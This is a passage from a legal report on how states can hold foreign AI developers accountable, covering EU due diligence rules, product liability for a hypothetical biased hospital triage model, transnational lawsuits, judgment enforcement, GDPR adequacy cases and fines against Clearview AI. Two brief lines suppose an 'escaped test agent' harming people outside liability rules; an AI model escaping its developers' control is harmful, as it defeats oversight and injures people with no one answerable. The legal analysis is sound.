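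Fresenius would first use information it already has or can easily get to identify where in its business severe harm is most likely. If triage software stood out, Fresenius would investigate it more closely and could ask the developer questions. Under the 2026 cuts, however, a buyer may question a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only when it cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. Lawmakers wanted to protect small suppliers from paperwork, but an AI developer with fewer than 5,000 employees can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Fresenius could argue that it has to ask because only the developer knows what is in the training data.

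If the developer would not correct the fault, Fresenius would have to refrain from new contracts and, as a last resort, suspend the service. It would not have to suspend the service if doing so would clearly cause more harm than the fault, and a hospital short of nurses might well argue that it would. Member states must ensure that contracts under their own law allow suspension. They cannot ensure this for a contract under Californian law, so Fresenius should negotiate a right to suspend before it signs.

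Companies must review their checks at least every five years and without undue delay after a significant change. The second requirement matters more for software that a developer may update every month, provided someone tells Fresenius about the update.

#### Penalties and national rules

A supervisory authority can investigate and fine a covered company. A non-EU developer with one EU branch is supervised by the authority of the country where the branch is located. Any other non-EU developer is supervised by the authority of the country where it earns most of its EU revenue. Non-EU developers must also appoint a representative in the EU. If a developer ignores a fine, the authority can name it publicly, and public buyers can consider its failure to comply when they award contracts. For a company that sells to public hospitals, the risk of losing contracts could matter more than a fine that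 can't be collected abroad.

Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I The European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) explains that each member state now decides whether a breach makes a company liable to victims. Where a company is liable, victims must receive full compensation. The EU also dropped a rule that would have applied these liability provisions even when a foreign country's law governed the claim, though a member state may still adopt one.

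The cuts also stop member states from imposing stricter general duties on the core steps, such as identifying and preventing harm. Member states may still adopt more specific rules for particular products, services or situations. The preamble gives new kinds of risk as one reason for this freedom, but it rules out due-diligence rules for a whole sector. A member state could therefore probably require every seller of triage software, whatever its turnover, to investigate ethnic bias, as long as the AI Act allowed it.

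Much will depend on the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission consulted on them in the summer of 2026 and plans to adopt them in early 2027, according to Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). IHRB (2026), a research institute on business and human rights, has urged the Commission to keep the directive firmly tied to the UN Guiding Principles. The guidelines would help AI developers most by clarifying how the directive treats harm from the use of a product.

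### The draft UN treaty

A binding treaty on business and human rights could make due diligence compulsory far beyond Europe. The Human Rights Council voted to start negotiations in 2014, with China in favour and the United States and the Council's EU members against. States were still negotiating the text at their eleventh session, in October 2025.

The 2023 draft treaty would require each party to impose due diligence on companies on its territory or under its control, make them liable for abuses, and open its courts to more victims. It would give the home state of a British or Chinese AI developer a clear duty to supervise that developer, which the European Court of Human Rights has declined to find in the European Convention.

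This depends on the developer's home state joining, and the United States has shown no interest. If only the importing state ratified, it would have to impose due diligence on the companies under its jurisdiction, which are the hospital, the local reseller, the firm that built the record-keeping program and any subsidiary the developer has there.

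## Can a person harmed by a foreign model get compensation?

A patient harmed by a foreign model can often get compensation, but usually from the hospital or another company in her own country. Treaties oblige her state to give her an effective way to claim it, but not to make the foreign developer pay. New EU rules on defective products will make a claim against the developer easier to win if she was physically injured, but a judgment against a company with no assets in the country can be very hard to collect.

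### What the treaties require

Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees "an effective remedy before a national authority" to anyone whose Convention rights are violated. Article 14 of the AI convention borrows this language. According to the Council of Europe, a remedy is effective if it can directly put the situation right, and accessible if it has enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful to the person. The drafters added that public-interest organisations may sometimes need to be able to complain. Such complaints would suit cases of biased triage, where no single patient can see the pattern.

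Neither article specifies who must pay. In *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), social services had left four children with abusive parents for years. The European Court of Human Rights held that compensation should in principle be available for breaches of the right to life and the ban on inhuman treatment. For deaths in hospitals, the Court requires independent courts that can establish what happened and hold those responsible to account. A civil claim may be enough if nobody acted intentionally.

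A state that lets the patient sue the hospital therefore has a good argument that it has done its duty. The argument fails if the hospital can avoid liability by blaming the model and the developer is out of reach, because the patient then has nobody to claim compensation from.

### Suing the hospital

The hospital is the easiest to sue because it is in the same country, probably has insurance, and keeps the records that show how long the patient waited. But in most countries she would have to prove that its care fell below the expected standard. The hospital could reply that it bought a respected product, that no rule required a bias test, and that other hospitals did not run one either.

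Discrimination law may help her more. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and does not require intent. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital has to prove there was none. This is probably her best claim if she waited longer because of her ethnicity but suffered no injury.

### Suing the developer in her own country

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective product is liable for the injury it causes, even if the maker was not at fault. "Product" now expressly includes software. According to the preamble, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this includes AI systems that customers use over the internet. The triage assistant is therefore a product in both variants, regardless of how trade lawyers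 classify it.

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May from 9 December. An assistant already on sale stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. If the developer later substantially modifies the assistant with an update, the new rules apply from the date of the update.

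#### Who answers for a foreign manufacturer?

The directive makes the developer liable wherever it is established. It also makes several parties inside the EU liable, because a claim against a distant company may be worthless.

| Party | When it is liable | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | Whenever the manufacturer is outside the EU | A local reseller of the service |
| Authorised representative | Whenever the manufacturer is outside the EU | Probably the representative the developer appointed under the AI Act |
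| Fulfilment service provider | Only if there is no importer or representative in the EU | Unlikely to exist, since these firms store and ship goods |
| Distributor | Only if it cannot name its supplier or a liable party in the EU within a month | A firm that bought the service from the reseller and sold it on |

The patient can claim the full amount from any one of the liable parties, who can then divide the cost among themselves. The authorised representative may be the most important of these parties. The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. This seems to cover the AI Act's representatives, though no court has confirmed it. A small firm that agreed to keep a developer's paperwork could have to pay for injuries in hospitals across Europe. Such firms will probably demand insurance or a guarantee from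 the developer before accepting the job.

If the hospital in variant A buys without a reseller, the representative may be the only target in the EU.

#### Proving the defect

The patient must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. If an expert reruns her case with only her ethnicity changed and her place in the queue improves, she has strong evidence that the assistant is defective and that the defect affected her. In variant A, she may need the developer's old version of the model or its records.

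Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The developer may have to compile the evidence in a form that a court can understand. Three presumptions then help her:

1. If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.
2. If the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court also presumes a defect. From December 2027 this could include the AI Act's rules on checking for bias.
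3. If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The preamble names machine learning as an example.

The developer can rebut each presumption. The first is especially useful against a foreign company, because the court can draw a conclusion from the company's refusal to disclose evidence without having to seize documents in California. It is less useful against a reseller, which has to disclose only the evidence it has and has probably never seen the training data.

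The developer cannot reduce the compensation it owes her by pointing out that nurses accepted the ranking, or rely on a contract that limits its liability to her. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, and courts must consider misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee.

The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be difficult to prove for ethnic bias in medical software, which researchers documented in 2019. Finland does not allow this defence at all, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith.

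#### Downloaded weights

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally qualify for this exclusion. Charging a price or taking personal data in return generally ends it, as under the AI Act.

It is less clear whether the directive's open-source exemption protects a company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid services. The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business, which favours the patient. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app in Austria, suggests in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the business context matters more than whether the product is free, but is unsure. Some open-weight models may fall outside the exemption for another reason. The preamble describes open-source software as software whose source code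 is public and which anyone may freely use and change, but many developers publish only weights, under licences that restrict their use.

If the exclusion protects the developer, the patient can still seek compensation from the hospital. A hospital that builds a triage system for its own use from a general-purpose model counts as a manufacturer, and the preamble makes clear that this includes publicly funded services. A manufacturer is liable for defective components it builds in, even open-source ones. The hospital might object that it only modified someone else's product and that the bias was in a part it didn't change, which is a valid defence for a modifier. This objection seems weak if the developer published a general model and the hospital turned it into a triage tool.

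#### Which losses count?

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the destruction of data, but not property used only for work or data used even partly for work. States decide whether to add compensation for pain and suffering.

Under the directive, discrimination and loss of privacy do not create liability by themselves. Suppose two patients wait four hours because the assistant ranked their ethnic group too low. If one loses a kidney as a result and the other recovers fully, only the first can claim against the developer. If the developer also leaked both patients' notes, neither could claim for the leak under the directive, though data-protection law gives a separate right to compensation.

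The directive therefore protects the right to life and health much better than the right to equal treatment. It would also do little for the victims of an escaped test agent, because a developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

#### Late national laws

EU states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished, publishing its act on 27 October. Januschewsky found that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

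A directive binds states, and a person cannot normally rely on it against a private company. If Spain misses the deadline for implementing the directive, a Spanish patient would have to sue an American developer under the old Spanish law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim compensation from the Spanish state. In *Francovich* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that Italy could owe compensation to workers who lost money because it had not implemented a directive on unpaid wages.

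### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people suing over someone's fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed that the fault caused what the system did. The directive also covered harm other than physical injury, so it could have helped the patient who recovered. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

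Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 parliamentary debate in which Socialist and Green members asked for new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development too, which would close the gap for escaped agents. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Her reply is weak on compensation because the Act gives victims no right to it. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, also argued for a new European approach in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* The Commission has not proposed a replacement.

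### Suing the developer in its home state

The patient could instead go to the developer's own courts, where its money is. The best precedents are four cases about mines and oil.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a British mining company and its Zambian subsidiary over water pollution from a copper mine. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed in England. It held that a parent company may owe a duty of care to people near its subsidiary's mine, depending on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on the relevant operations. The court applied the ordinary law of negligence rather than a special rule for parent companies. It added that a parent might owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries but did not.

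In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the lower courts had thrown out claims by more than 40,000 Nigerians against the parent company over oil spills in the Niger Delta. The Supreme Court reversed this because those courts had in effect tried the case before seeing the company's internal documents. It also rejected the idea that group-wide policies can never create a duty of care.

The Hague Court of Appeal was the only one of the four courts to rule on liability. Its 2021 ruling came in a case that four Nigerian farmers and the environmental group Milieudefensie had brought over oil spills from Shell's pipelines. The court ordered Shell's Nigerian subsidiary to compensate farmers for two of the spills, and held that the parent also had a duty to make sure one pipeline got a leak-detection system. In 2022, Shell agreed to pay €15 million without admitting liability.

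In *Nevsun v Araya* (2020), Eritrean workers said they had been forced to work at a mine partly owned by a Canadian company. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four that they could argue that the company had broken customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. The parties settled, so no court decided whether a company can be liable for breaking that law.

#### What carries over to a developer?

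A developer with no subsidiary where the harm happens is in some ways easier to sue than Vedanta was. The villagers had to show that Vedanta was responsible for its subsidiary's mine. In variant A, the developer runs the triage model itself, so the patient doesn't have to prove responsibility for another company's actions. The point in *Okpabi* about internal documents applies equally, because the patient cannot know what the developer's tests found until she sees its documents.

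Variant B is closer to the mining cases but worse for her, because the developer does not supervise the hospital. She could rely on the developer's public claims, as the Zambian villagers did, if it had advertised the model as tested for medical use. A general promise to develop AI responsibly would probably not be enough.

*Nevsun* probably adds nothing to her claim. The workers in that case alleged forced labour, slavery and crimes against humanity, which international law prohibits most strongly. Unintended bias in a queue is not in that category, and she would have a better claim in ordinary negligence.

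#### Will the court hear the case?

Courts in EU countries generally cannot turn away a claim against a company based there, so a patient from Senegal could sue a French developer in France. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that EU states should provide civil liability for breaches of the due-diligence rules, even though the EU no longer requires them to.

English courts followed the same rule when they decided *Vedanta*, but since Brexit they can again send a case to a clearly more suitable court abroad. The Supreme Court thought Zambia was the natural place for that trial, but let the claim against the subsidiary stay in England because the villagers could not realistically fund a case there, an argument that a patient from Spain could not make.

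American courts can also decline to hear such cases. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the families of Scottish passengers killed in a plane crash in Scotland sued the American manufacturers in the United States. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to dismiss the case in favour of a Scottish court, although Scottish law was less generous to the families. A patient suing an American developer would face the same objection, since she, the hospital and most of the witnesses are in her own country. Judges often dismiss on condition that the company accepts the foreign court's jurisdiction, which would help her if she later had to enforce a judgment.

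### Collecting a judgment abroad

If the patient wins in her own country but the developer has no assets there, she must ask a court in the developer's home state to enforce the judgment. This is routine within the EU. Elsewhere, that court will first ask whether the original court had any authority over the company.

A person can win a judgment against a foreign company and still be unable to enforce it in the company's home country. Texan workers with asbestos disease sued Cape, an English company, in Texas. Cape had no assets left there and ignored the case, so the Texas court ruled for more than 200 claimants by default. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment because Cape had neither been present in the United States nor accepted the Texas court's jurisdiction. A British AI developer that serves foreign users only from servers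 in Britain could make the same argument.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which now binds the EU and the United Kingdom, would not necessarily help an injured person enforce a judgment against a foreign developer. For injury claims, it requires enforcement if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment, and the developer would argue that it trained and ran the model elsewhere. A state may still enforce such a judgment under its own law. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China is not a party.

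In the United States, enforcement depends mostly on state law. American courts are fairly willing to enforce foreign awards of damages, but they can refuse if the foreign proceedings were unfair. They don't enforce foreign fines, which is one reason regulators find fines hard to collect. In 2009 a federal court in Florida refused to enforce a $97 million Nicaraguan judgment for banana workers against Dole and Dow, partly because Nicaraguan law presumed that a pesticide had made the workers sterile and gave the companies no real chance to disprove it. Judgments that rely on the EU's presumptions should be easier to enforce because a developer can rebut those presumptions. Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or if the other country would enforce Chinese ones, but they can refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction.

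The hospital may be better placed than the patient to recover money from the developer. In variant A, its contract can provide for arbitration, and both the United States and China belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which requires states to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. The hospital could pay the patient and then claim the amount from the developer. In variant B, there is usually no such contract, and free licences normally disclaim all liability.

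The state can also arrange compensation, since the European Union allows member states to use or create schemes for people who cannot recover damages from anyone liable, preferably without public money. A levy on companies that sell medical software could fund such a scheme. Patients would then not have to depend on a court in California or Hangzhou, and the state would have a much stronger defence if a patient complained under Article 13.

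## What has data-protection adequacy achieved?

EU rules on sending personal data abroad have led several governments to strengthen their privacy laws, but they have rarely stopped a large company from transferring data. The rules are still the most developed system in which one legal order judges whether another protects a fundamental right well enough. A state that imports AI could judge the AI laws of developers' home states in a similar way. The comparison is only partial, because data leave a country through a local company that the state can fine, whereas a foreign developer's model enters from outside.

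### How data may leave the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets companies send personal data freely to a non-EU country only if the European Commission has decided that the country protects the data adequately. According to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (a body of national privacy regulators) gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the text, and the Commission adopts it. Companies can then treat a transfer to that country like a transfer within the EU.

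Without an adequacy decision, the company sending the data (the exporter) usually signs standard contract clauses with the recipient. A contract does not bind the recipient's government, so the exporter must also check whether the country's law and practice would let the recipient keep its promises. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), which supervises most of the big American platforms in Europe, says the exporter must "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The foreign rules can differ from the EU's if they protect people about as well.

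The European Commission has recognised 16 countries and territories as providing adequate data protection: Andorra, Argentina, Brazil, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Israel, the Isle of Man, Japan, Jersey, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. It added the European Patent Organisation in 2025 and Brazil, the latest country, in January 2026 (European Commission records). The Canadian decision covers only commercial organisations, and the American one covers only companies that join a special framework. China has no adequacy decision.

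### Schrems and the American arrangements

The phrase "essentially equivalent" comes from the EU's Court of Justice, which derived it from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Like the European Convention, the Charter protects private life and the right to an effective remedy. It also includes a separate right to the protection of personal data.

In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where Edward Snowden had just revealed the scale of government surveillance. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had approved such transfers under Safe Harbor, an arrangement in which American companies promised to follow a list of privacy principles. The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 in *Schrems I* because the principles bound only the companies and the Commission had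 never established that American law limited what the government could take from them. The Court held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to private life, and that leaving people without any legal remedy violates the essence of the right to judicial protection.

Its replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted four years. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary. The ombudsperson who was supposed to handle Europeans' complaints was not independent and could not give binding orders to intelligence agencies. The Court upheld the standard clauses but made exporters responsible for checking the destination's law and stopping the transfer if they could not make it safe. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy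 Framework* (2025) traces both rulings to the same two failings, in privacy and redress.

Neither ruling bound the United States, because the Court was reviewing the Commission's decisions under EU law. The US government negotiated anyway because American companies needed the data.

The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. Allioui (2025) notes in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that Latombe also sits on the board of the French privacy regulator but sued in a personal capacity. He argued that a new American redress court was not independent and that intelligence agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

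The General Court rejected the whole claim on 3 September 2025. It relied on rules that protect the redress court's judges from interference and from dismissal without cause, and held that review after the data have been collected can be enough. It assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, so it did not consider later changes in Washington. In *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, Nash (2025) considers the framework politically fragile and notes that the Court of Justice has not tested it. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025), and the appeal was still pending in November 2026.

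In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces the promises companies make under the framework. The ruling is a newer threat because the EU Charter requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. noyb, the organisation that Schrems founded, gives its view in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). In July the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to review the framework.

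Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that EU and US officials said in November that the FTC could still do its job. The Commission's representative argued that the American ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The distinction is fair, but Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield also depended on American assurances. Schrems said in August that a new legal challenge was being drafted.

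### What other governments changed

Japan agreed to supplementary rules before the European Commission recognised its data protection as adequate in 2019. The rules bind Japanese companies that receive data from the EU, and the Japanese regulator can enforce them. For example, they give extra protection to data about a person's sexual orientation or trade-union membership. They also let people see and correct data that a company plans to delete within six months, a right Japanese law did not then provide. At first only people whose data came from the EU benefited, but Japan later removed the six-month exception for everyone.

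In South Korea, the change was more general. Earlier talks had stalled, partly because the country's data-protection commission lacked independence and enforcement powers. A 2020 reform made the commission an independent authority and gave it powers that other agencies had held, and the EU's decision followed in December 2021. Korea also had its own reasons for the reform, such as making data easier for businesses to use, so the reform can't be attributed to the EU alone.

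The United States created the Data Protection Review Court in 2022 through an executive order and a regulation. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to their national regulator, which passes the complaint to an official in the American intelligence service. The person can then ask the court to review the official's decision, and the court's rulings bind the intelligence agencies. The court will not tell the person whether anyone spied on them, but it gives foreigners a remedy they did not have before. A future president could abolish it by revoking the order.

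Brazil and the EU recognised each other's data-protection standards as adequate in January 2026. Kennedys' *EU* describes two coordinated but legally independent decisions. According to Kanstinger's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (2026), Brazil already had a law close to the GDPR, and the European Data Protection Board had highlighted the similarity.

### Is the Commission too lenient?

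The Commission decides whether a country protects data well enough, but it also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* describes the Brazilian decision as part of a broader trade partnership. In May 2023 the European Parliament urged the Commission not to adopt the new American framework, but the Commission adopted it two months later. In January 2024 the Commission kept all eleven decisions that predated the GDPR, including Israel's. Civil-society groups have since asked it to reconsider the Israeli decision.

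The American record supports this criticism. Safe Harbor operated from 2000 to 2015 and Privacy Shield from 2016 to 2020, so companies relied for about 19 years on approvals that the Court of Justice later found invalid. Those rulings alone did not entitle people whose data went to the United States in those years to compensation.

The Commission can reply that adequacy decisions have practical benefits. More than 3,700 organisations participate in the current US framework, and many would struggle to assess US surveillance law by themselves. Refusing a decision would also not necessarily keep data in Europe. There was no framework for almost three years after *Schrems II*, yet Facebook kept transferring data to the United States.

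### Three fines for unlawful transfers

Regulators have imposed three very large fines for transfers, totalling just over €2 billion.

| | Meta (Facebook) | Uber | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator and date | Ireland, May 2023 | Netherlands, July 2024 | Ireland, May 2025 |
| Destination | United States | United States | China |
| Fine | €1.2 billion | €290 million | €530 million |
| Order | Suspend transfers within five months and stop unlawful processing in the US within six | No order to stop, because Uber had joined the new framework | Comply within six months or suspend transfers |
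| Appeals | Able to proceed since February 2026 | Listed as pending in July 2026 | Breaches upheld in June 2026, orders cancelled and sent back |

Meta had used the standard clauses and added its own safeguards after *Schrems II*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that these did not address the risks to people's fundamental rights (*Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*). The commission had not wanted to impose a fine, but the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, required one. *Data transfers* (Kowalski and Hunt, 2023) describes Meta's challenge to the board's decision.

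That challenge had to wait for a ruling in another Meta case, about WhatsApp. *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* (Newman, 2026) reports that the Court of Justice revived Meta's appeal in February 2026 by holding that companies can challenge the board's binding decisions directly. The order to suspend transfers never took effect in practice because the EU adopted the new framework in July 2023, before either deadline expired.

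According to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, the Uber case began when a French human-rights group complained on behalf of 172 drivers. Uber had kept sensitive information about European drivers on American servers for about two years without the standard clauses. It had dropped the clauses in 2021 after the Commission indicated that they were not meant for recipients already subject to the GDPR. Uber called the fine unjustified (Corder 2024, *Uber slapped with $324 million fine for sharing drivers' personal details*), and a tracker of technology fines still listed it as under appeal in July 2026 (Gupta 2024, *Uber fined €290M over EU driver-data transfers*). The case shows that a law can apply directly to a foreign company without making clear which safeguards the company needs.

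TikTok stored European data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could open it remotely, which counts as a transfer to China. In its own assessment, TikTok identified Chinese security laws that differ from EU standards, and the Irish regulator found that the company had not shown how it would protect the data from them. During the inquiry TikTok said it stored no European data in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had stored some there.

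The Irish courts let the transfers continue during the appeal, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in April 2026, as RTÉ reported. In June the High Court upheld the regulator's findings that TikTok had broken the law. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the court still cancelled the corrective orders, because the regulator had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had dismissed the company's new privacy measures without giving reasons. The regulator must now decide again whether to stop the transfers, which The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* calls a partial reprieve. The court dealt with the amount of the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June.

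Collecting the money is very slow in Ireland. By September 2026 the Irish regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines of all kinds, but companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026):

€20 million ÷ €4.5 billion ≈ 0.4%

A company doesn't have to pay an Irish data-protection fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal automatically suspends payment (Irish Legal News, *High Court*, on TikTok's case). Meta and TikTok have therefore paid little or none of their fines for data transfers so far, although both have large European subsidiaries.

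### Data going out, a model coming in

When a person's data go to another country, that country's government may be able to read them, and the person may have no rights there. It therefore makes sense for the EU to examine the foreign state as a whole. But when a foreign model ranks a patient, she stays in her own country, where its laws and courts still protect her. The law of the developer's country matters mainly for what the developer did before the model arrived, such as how it chose the training data and whether it tested for bias.

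In variant A of the triage assistant, the hospital sends patient notes to the developer abroad, so a hospital in the EU is an exporter under the GDPR. It can send the notes freely to an American developer that has joined the framework. To send them to a Chinese developer, it would need the standard clauses and an assessment of Chinese law, and TikTok's experience suggests that few hospitals could produce a convincing assessment. In variant B, the hospital runs a downloaded model and the notes stay in the hospital, so the transfer rules do not apply, even if the model is Chinese.

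EU data law therefore gives hospitals a reason to run foreign models on their own computers. It does not address bias, because a model can be badly biased or carefully tested whether or not the EU considers its home country's data protection adequate.

### Could a hospital play the exporter's part?

Regulators enforce the transfer rules against data exporters within their reach. Meta, Uber and TikTok all exported data through European companies that regulators could investigate and fine. With a foreign AI model, the closest equivalent to the exporter is the deployer, in this case the hospital.

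European regulators have applied the EU's rules on sending personal data abroad to Google Analytics, an American tool that many websites use to count visitors. In 2020 the privacy group noyb filed 101 complaints about websites that sent data to Google or Facebook. From late 2021 the Austrian, French and Italian regulators found that website operators using the tool had broken the transfer rules. The Austrian regulator rejected the complaint against Google itself because the rules bind the exporter of the data, not the recipient. In March 2022 Google announced that the new version of the tool would stop recording visitors' internet addresses. The rulings may not have been the only cause, but pressure on many small customers can matter to a large supplier.

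In the TikTok judgment, the High Court held that the regulator did not have to examine Chinese law itself, because a gap in the exporter's own assessment was enough to establish a breach. A health regulator could have the same power over triage software. It could establish a breach by showing that the hospital had no adequate evidence that the model was fair, without proving that the model was biased. This would be especially helpful in variant A, where inspectors cannot open the model.

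The comparison has limits. Fining TikTok's Irish company costs TikTok money, whereas fining a hospital takes money from patient care and may cost the developer nothing. A local reseller or the developer's own subsidiary would be a better target if there is one. Hospitals are also poorly equipped to judge a model, just as most companies are to judge American surveillance law. Adequacy's main practical benefit is that the Commission makes one assessment for everyone. A national body could likewise test each version of a triage assistant once and publish the result, so a hospital would only have to check that it was using the approved version.

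### What would an equivalence finding need?

The EU AI Act does not let the Commission find that another country's AI law is equivalent. If the EU or another importing state created such a procedure, the data-protection cases suggest what it would have to establish:

1. The home state's law covers models that developers supply only to foreign customers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI would fail this test.
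2. The law requires what matters to the people affected, such as bias tests, records of the training data and notice of changes. General promises of safety would not be enough.
3. An independent regulator can examine the model and share what it finds with foreign authorities.
4. A foreign patient can complain and get a binding decision, as Europeans can in the American redress court.
5. The importing state reviews the finding regularly and can suspend it quickly if the home state changes its law.

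The United States would probably fail most of these tests. The White House accord is voluntary. The FTC might be able to act against a company that publicly broke its promises, as it can under the data framework, but that would depend on what the company had promised. South Korea comes closer because its AI Basic Act is binding, although the Act's small fines would count against it. Britain has no general AI law to assess.

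When the Commission assesses adequacy under the GDPR, it should take into account whether a country has joined the Council of Europe's data-protection convention, which is open to states outside Europe. It could also count membership of the AI convention as evidence, but ratification would prove little by itself because its rules on private companies are so loose.

### Proposals for recognition

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, by checking whether their oversight of AI met agreed standards. Participating states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. This would be much harsher than data adequacy, which lets exporters of data use contract clauses when the destination country has no adequacy decision. Such a broad ban would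 also be hard to defend under trade law. A poor country with a small regulator might lose its export markets even if it had never developed a dangerous model.

EU financial law offers a more precise pattern. A foreign clearing house, which guarantees trades between banks, needs two approvals to serve EU banks directly. The Commission must find its home country's rules equivalent, and the EU's securities regulator must then recognise the individual clearing house. Recognition also requires a co-operation agreement with the foreign supervisor. For AI, the first step could establish whether a home regulator's inspections were reliable, and the second could cover a particular developer or model. The importing state would then not have to assume that a triage assistant was good because the law in its home country was.

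The AI Act has a narrower provision. Article 39 allows testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to assess AI systems for the EU market, provided they meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under such an agreement, a developer in Seoul could have its system assessed locally against European rules. The Act's preamble asks the Commission to pursue these agreements. The EU already has them for other products with countries including Japan, Australia and the United States, but those agreements predate the Act.

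Article 39 would rarely help with the triage assistant, because the Act lets providers of emergency-triage systems assess those systems themselves. It could matter if the assistant also counted as a medical device, for which EU law often requires an outside assessor. Under Article 39, a foreign body must still apply the EU's standards instead of its own country's.

Politics can interrupt even this technical kind of recognition, as it did for Switzerland. The EU had long accepted Swiss assessments of medical devices under a mutual-recognition agreement. In 2021, when talks on a wider treaty with Switzerland collapsed, the EU did not update the agreement's chapter on medical devices. Swiss manufacturers then needed representatives in the EU, although nobody had shown that their devices had become less safe.

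WTO rules on services allow a state to recognise another country's standards, but it must give other interested members a fair chance to negotiate similar recognition. A state that accepted Korean bias tests would therefore have to consider American ones seriously, even if it eventually rejected them. The state should also decide in advance what hospitals must do if it withdraws recognition. The Court of Justice gave companies no transition period in *Schrems II*, but a hospital that switched off its triage assistant overnight could endanger the patients the rule was meant to protect.

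## What happened when regulators acted against foreign AI firms?

Regulators have imposed large fines on foreign AI firms but collected very little of the money. Orders that threatened a company's access to users worked better, at least when the company wanted those users. Most of the firms in these cases had no European subsidiary when the dispute began, so regulators had no local company to investigate and fine, as they had with Meta and TikTok.

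### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photos of faces from public websites and sells a search tool to police forces. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the tool returns matching photos with links to their source pages. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it monitors the behaviour of people inside it. Britain kept the same rule after Brexit, and five regulators relied on it against Clearview.

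| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
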